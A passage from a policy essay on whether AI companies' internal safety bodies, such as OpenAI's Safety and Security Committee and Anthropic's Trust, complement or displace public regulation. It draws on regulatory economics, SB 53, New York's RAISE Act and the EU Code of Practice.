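5. If managers overrule the group, its director must tell the agency. Keeping quiet is a crime.

6. Breaking the approved rules is against the law, even though the company wrote them.

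Ayres and Braithwaite later included a revised version of the scheme in their book. The fifth part is the most useful for AI companies because it helps the government decide which developers to investigate. A public agency can't follow every test at every developer, but it can investigate the one whose managers overruled their safety staff three times in a year. Braithwaite also considered having the group report to a committee of outside directors instead, but thought this would be weaker. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could receive such reports, but a state official would learn of them only if somebody passed them on.

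The scheme depends on an agency that can recognise weak rules. If its staff couldn't tell a good test for dangerous knowledge from a poor one, they might approve the poor one, and the company could cite the approval after an accident.

Governments have used milder versions of the idea. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) apply the title's term to rules that require a company to plan for a hazard without telling it which equipment to use or what result to achieve. American meat inspectors used to rely largely on looking at and smelling carcasses, which doesn't reveal bacteria. Rules issued in 1996 require each meat or poultry plant to find the points in its process where it can control contamination, set a limit for each, check that the limits are met, and record what it does whenever a limit isn't met. The government can read the plan and the records and take its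 own samples, but the plant doesn't need approval for the plan beforehand.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that this approach works best where companies differ from one another and regulators find it hard to measure the harm they want to prevent. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, since there is no standard measure of how likely a model is to escape control. It may not fully meet the first, because a well-staffed agency could write rules for each of the few frontier developers. The approach is also inherently difficult because people disagree about what good management is. An AI inspector may have little to go on besides a company's paperwork, unlike a meat inspector, who can also test the meat.

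In environmental policy, Coglianese and Nash (2005) concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such strategies can do some good but are not reliable enough to be society's main protection. So the law can use a company's internal controls, but it probably needs other rules as well.

### Restraining yourself just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, give the clearest account of how self-regulation could take the place of law. In their model, getting a law passed is expensive because people have to organise, hire experts and lobby. They will do so only if the law would improve things by more than the campaign costs. An industry can therefore prevent a law by improving things a little itself, so that the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies a campaign.

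In this model, companies keep the public out of politics by making the public better off, whereas economists usually picture a company keeping a competitor out of its market by making the competitor's prospects worse.

Suppose a campaign would win a law requiring 80 units of safety. Each unit is worth $1 million to the public and costs the industry $500,000. The campaign would cost the public $30 million.

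| | Industry does nothing first | Industry provides 51 units voluntarily |
|---|---|---|
| What a law would add | 80 units, worth $80 million | 29 units, worth $29 million |
| Is a $30 million campaign worthwhile? | Yes | No |
| Safety the public ends up with | 80 units | 51 units |
| Public's benefit after campaign costs | $50 million | $51 million |
| Industry's cost of safety | $40 million | $25.5 million |

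The industry saves $14.5 million, and the public is $1 million better off because it avoids the cost of a campaign, even though it gets much less safety than the law would have required. The result depends heavily on how hard it is to pass a law. If a campaign cost $60 million, the industry would need to provide only 21 units.

The model is fairly favourable to self-regulation, and Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which it leaves nobody worse off. Two of the example's assumptions are doubtful for AI companies. One is that the public can see how much safety it is getting. People can see that Anthropic has a Trust and OpenAI has a committee, but they can't see most of what either body does. If the public believed it had 51 units of safety but had only 20, it would still not campaign, and would be $30 million worse off than with the law.

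The other assumption is that the restraint lasts. Harrow AI could set up its Release Council while legislators were debating a bill, then delete the bylaw that created it once they had turned to other business. Campaigners could start again with the money they had saved, but that wouldn't help if an accident happened first. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, modelled regulation, self-regulation and boycotts together, and found that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. Delays matter more in an industry whose products improve every few months.

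If an inside body displaces a law, it does less damage when the company can't easily abolish it, because the public at least keeps the oversight it was promised. The worst case is a visible body that the company can easily remove.

There is some evidence that companies respond to the threat of regulation. Maxwell and colleagues used membership of conservation groups to gauge how likely people were to demand new rules, and found that companies released less toxic waste when membership was higher. That fits the model, although membership may also reflect local attitudes that influence companies in other ways.

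If AI developers restrain themselves because they fear regulation, removing that threat should weaken their restraint. President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Justice to look for state AI laws it could challenge in court, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). If developers came to believe that no state law would survive, they would have one less reason to keep overseers who cost them money.

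### One company or a whole industry

The economist Thomas Lyon compared two cases in which companies did more than the law required, for opposite reasons (*Green Firms Bearing Gifts*, *Regulation*, 2003).

After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, American chemical companies feared many new rules. Their trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members to follow it. Lyon says one of the programme's key aims was to forestall excessive government intervention, and a past president of the association called it the industry's "franchise to operate".

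DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, wanted a stricter rule on these chemicals, which damage the ozone layer. Its patents had expired and profits were low. In 1988 it volunteered to stop making CFCs, and it led the world in developing substitutes. In 1990, after DuPont had shown that a complete phase-out was affordable, governments agreed to one. DuPont gained more than any other company from the change.

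When a whole industry agrees to restrain itself, it may be trying to avoid a law. A company that restrains itself when its rivals haven't may want a law that requires them to do the same. Anthropic and OpenAI look more like the second case, as DuPont did, because Google, Meta and xAI have announced no comparable body with power over their AI models.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme didn't prevent regulation altogether. In 1990 Congress ordered new rules on chemical accidents, and the result, issued in 1992, is one of Coglianese and Lazer's main examples of management-based regulation. Within eight years of Bhopal, American chemical plants had both a voluntary programme and a compulsory one. The compulsory rules might have been stricter without Responsible Care, but there is no comparison case to show whether they would have been.

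### Does self-restraint change people's minds?

Experiments can partly make up for that. Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether voluntary environmental programmes make people less interested in regulation. They ran separate experiments on voters, on activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon, and on government officials. One of the six proposed regulations was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink.

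Fairly modest voluntary programmes reduced support for much stricter regulation in all three groups, even among activists and officials, who follow these issues and have seen companies make promises before. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

*Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) reports two studies of how people react when companies adopt politically disputed practices, such as selling only cage-free eggs. News that companies had changed their practices could increase support for a law requiring the change, though the effect depended on people's politics.

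The two results may differ because the studies asked about different kinds of laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies were already doing, and the companies had shown it was possible. The laws in the study by Malhotra and colleagues went much further than the companies had, so the companies' actions gave people a reason to accept something weaker than the law. If this is right, Anthropic's Trust might make people more willing to require trusts at other AI companies, but less willing to create a regulator that could order Anthropic to stop training a model.

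Both papers measured what people think about a proposal, not what a legislature does. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on AI safety committees, and few voters have heard of the Trust or the SSC. Officials and activists are more likely to know about them, so the most relevant finding is probably that these groups also respond to voluntary programmes. The importance of industry-wide action suggests that inside bodies at two companies don't yet displace much regulation. Embedded evaluators might displace more if every large developer admitted them.

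### Two attorneys general and a committee

OpenAI's case is the best evidence from the AI industry that an inside body can support public oversight. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) already existed when the attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the company's restructuring, and they secured most of the legal protection the committee now has.

The SSC also gives the states a way to oversee the company. As Not For Private Gain explained in 2025, OpenAI's original plan would have ended the charity's control of the business and, with it, nearly all of the states' oversight. The states kept safety decisions with a committee of the charity, so those decisions remain subject to charity law. In principle, an attorney general could intervene if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

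The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI to promptly give the state the contract that sets out the committee's approval right, along with any important changes to it. The state, unlike the public, can therefore check whether a launch needs the committee's agreement.

The memorandum even gives some official standing to rules OpenAI wrote for itself. The company must publish the OpenAI Charter, an older statement of principles, as its guide to carrying out its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any other project that shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. This partly resembles Braithwaite's idea of rules that a company writes and a government ratifies. But Not For Private Gain noted that the promise would bind the company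 legally only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, and it isn't.

The agreement also fits the forestalling model. OpenAI needed the attorneys general not to object to its restructuring, so it conceded enough to satisfy them. A long court case might have won the public more than the agreement did, or it might have won nothing.

The committee hasn't made California less willing to act. In November 2026, about a year after the agreement, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. But attorneys general don't have the same power over companies without a controlling charity, such as Anthropic, Google and Meta, so overseers at those companies would need a statute to give them similar legal backing.

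### What current laws ask for

California passed such a statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to a digest on CalMatters. The framework must cover the company's internal governance, as the law firm ZwillGen explains, as well as how it assesses and reduces risk. SB 53 also requires developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors every quarter.

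The quarterly reports give directors information that managers might have preferred to keep to themselves, so the law does support inside bodies in a small way. But it doesn't require a safety committee or specify who should sit on one. If a developer described a system in which the chief executive decides everything, that would still count as a description of its internal governance.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul first signed it in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version would have required developers to designate senior people responsible for compliance. The amended version requires developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things,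 their internal governance, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

This was a loss for anyone who wants the law to support inside overseers, because a description doesn't give officials a designated person to contact. The amendments brought the act closer to California's, most likely because the governor wanted similar rules in both states. They aren't evidence that New York thought companies' own overseers had made the requirement unnecessary.

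New York is stricter about incidents. Developers must report them within 72 hours, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*, and the state's attorney general can enforce some of their obligations. The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from models a company uses internally (The Computer & Internet Lawyer, 2026). It would be odd for a company's own safety committee to learn of a serious incident later than state officials do.

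The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, comes closest to requiring an inside overseer. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. They agree to assign responsibility for overseeing the most serious risks, which they can give to a committee of the board's supervisory side or to another suitable independent body. They should also put an executive who doesn't run the research or products that create those risks in charge of monitoring them.

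| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Internal governance | Describe it in a published framework | Describe it in a published framework | Assign oversight, monitoring and other roles |
| Must an independent body oversee safety? | No | No | Roughly, but it need only be separate from the executives |
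| Must that body be able to stop a release? | No | No | No |
| Must the company protect its members from removal? | No | No | No |

OpenAI's SSC and the safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board both appear to do more than any of these texts requires. Large American banks face much stricter rules about who sits on their risk committees. Legislators who wanted similar rules for AI companies would have to define independence and expertise, which wasn't necessary for SB 53 and the RAISE Act because they require only a description.

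### A narrower rulebook for the law

A law that holds a company to its own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for its own use, and later wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the European code. It can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking the later framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and called the later one a watered-down version of the earlier one.

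| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model with Critical capabilities | OpenAI should stop developing it until it has specified adequate safeguards | No matching commitment |
| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them on evaluations and on testing safeguards | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Safety Advisory Group | Responsible for judging threats, thresholds and safeguards | No matching responsibility |
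| Models used inside the company | Covered | Covers mostly models released outside |

The last difference stands out because the Hugging Face incident began with models that OpenAI had not released. It is also awkward in a document written to satisfy SB 53, which requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

In its defence, OpenAI could reasonably argue that companies might stop setting ambitious targets if they could be fined for missing any of them. A modest legal document may therefore allow a company to keep a more demanding voluntary one. The Preparedness Framework did remain in effect, and OpenAI paused some training under it when Astra approached Critical capability. But OpenAI can drop the commitments that matter most in an emergency without breaking SB 53. Some critics have claimed that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws by releasing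 an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and that claim may have made its lawyers more careful about what they put in writing.

Braithwaite's scheme deals with this problem in its second step, where an agency sends weak rules back. SB 53 has no such step. California could add one or, more simply, require each company's legal framework to include every safety commitment it advertises elsewhere. Some companies would then advertise less, but customers and employees could at least see which commitments had disappeared.

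OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) could help without any change in the law. OpenAI has promised to have the committee approve its framework on model launches. If it did the same for the framework written for regulators, its lawyers would need to explain each omission to people whose duty is to OpenAI's mission.

### What the companies ask legislators for

Anthropic has asked for more regulation. Dario Amodei's November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed that the law require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training, and companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

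None of these proposals would require other companies to set up a trust or a safety committee. They rely on outsiders and the government, which suggests that Amodei doesn't regard Anthropic's Trust as a sufficient check on the company. This is evidence against the displacement hypothesis, but it covers only one company's public statements.

In October 2026, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would not have required evaluators to have a licence. Safety advocates said the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

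The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that part of the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law replaced SB 53 and the RAISE Act but had no section on internal governance, developers would no longer have to tell the public how they govern themselves, and directors could lose their quarterly reports from staff. California's agreement with the OpenAI Foundation would be more likely to survive, because it is based on charity law and OpenAI's consent.

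The safety advocates thought Anthropic wanted too little law, while David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought it wanted too much. Axios reported that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term usually means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, for example by supporting rules that small competitors can't afford. DuPont's campaign against CFCs would fit, since DuPont gained a market from the ban.

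Anthropic has a similar opportunity. It already admits embedded evaluators, so a law requiring them would burden it less than a rival that has none. A rule that slowed every developer would also let Anthropic be cautious without losing its position in the market. But a company can profit from a good rule, and phasing out CFCs protected the ozone layer regardless of DuPont's motives. To show that Anthropic had captured the process, Sacks would need to point to provisions that burden its rivals without making anyone safer.

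Both criticisms concern what Anthropic wants the law to contain, and neither depends on Anthropic having told legislators that the Trust makes a law unnecessary. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic came closer to saying the opposite, because it gave the law's failure to keep up with AI as one reason for creating the Trust. Bret Taylor of OpenAI played down the Foundation's role, but he did so while testifying in a private lawsuit, not in a debate about regulation.

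In 2025 a financial regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, openly used private governance as a reason to withdraw its proposed rules for exchanges. The suspicion that AI developers use the Trust or the SSC to argue against regulation is still unproven, but it isn't unreasonable, because much lobbying happens in private and the public learned of Anthropic's bill only through a leak.

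If a company argued that its safety committee was good enough to replace regulation, legislators could offer to write the committee into law. The company would have to keep the committee, tell the state whenever managers overruled it, and get the state's consent before weakening it. A company that believed its committee could replace regulation would have little reason to refuse.
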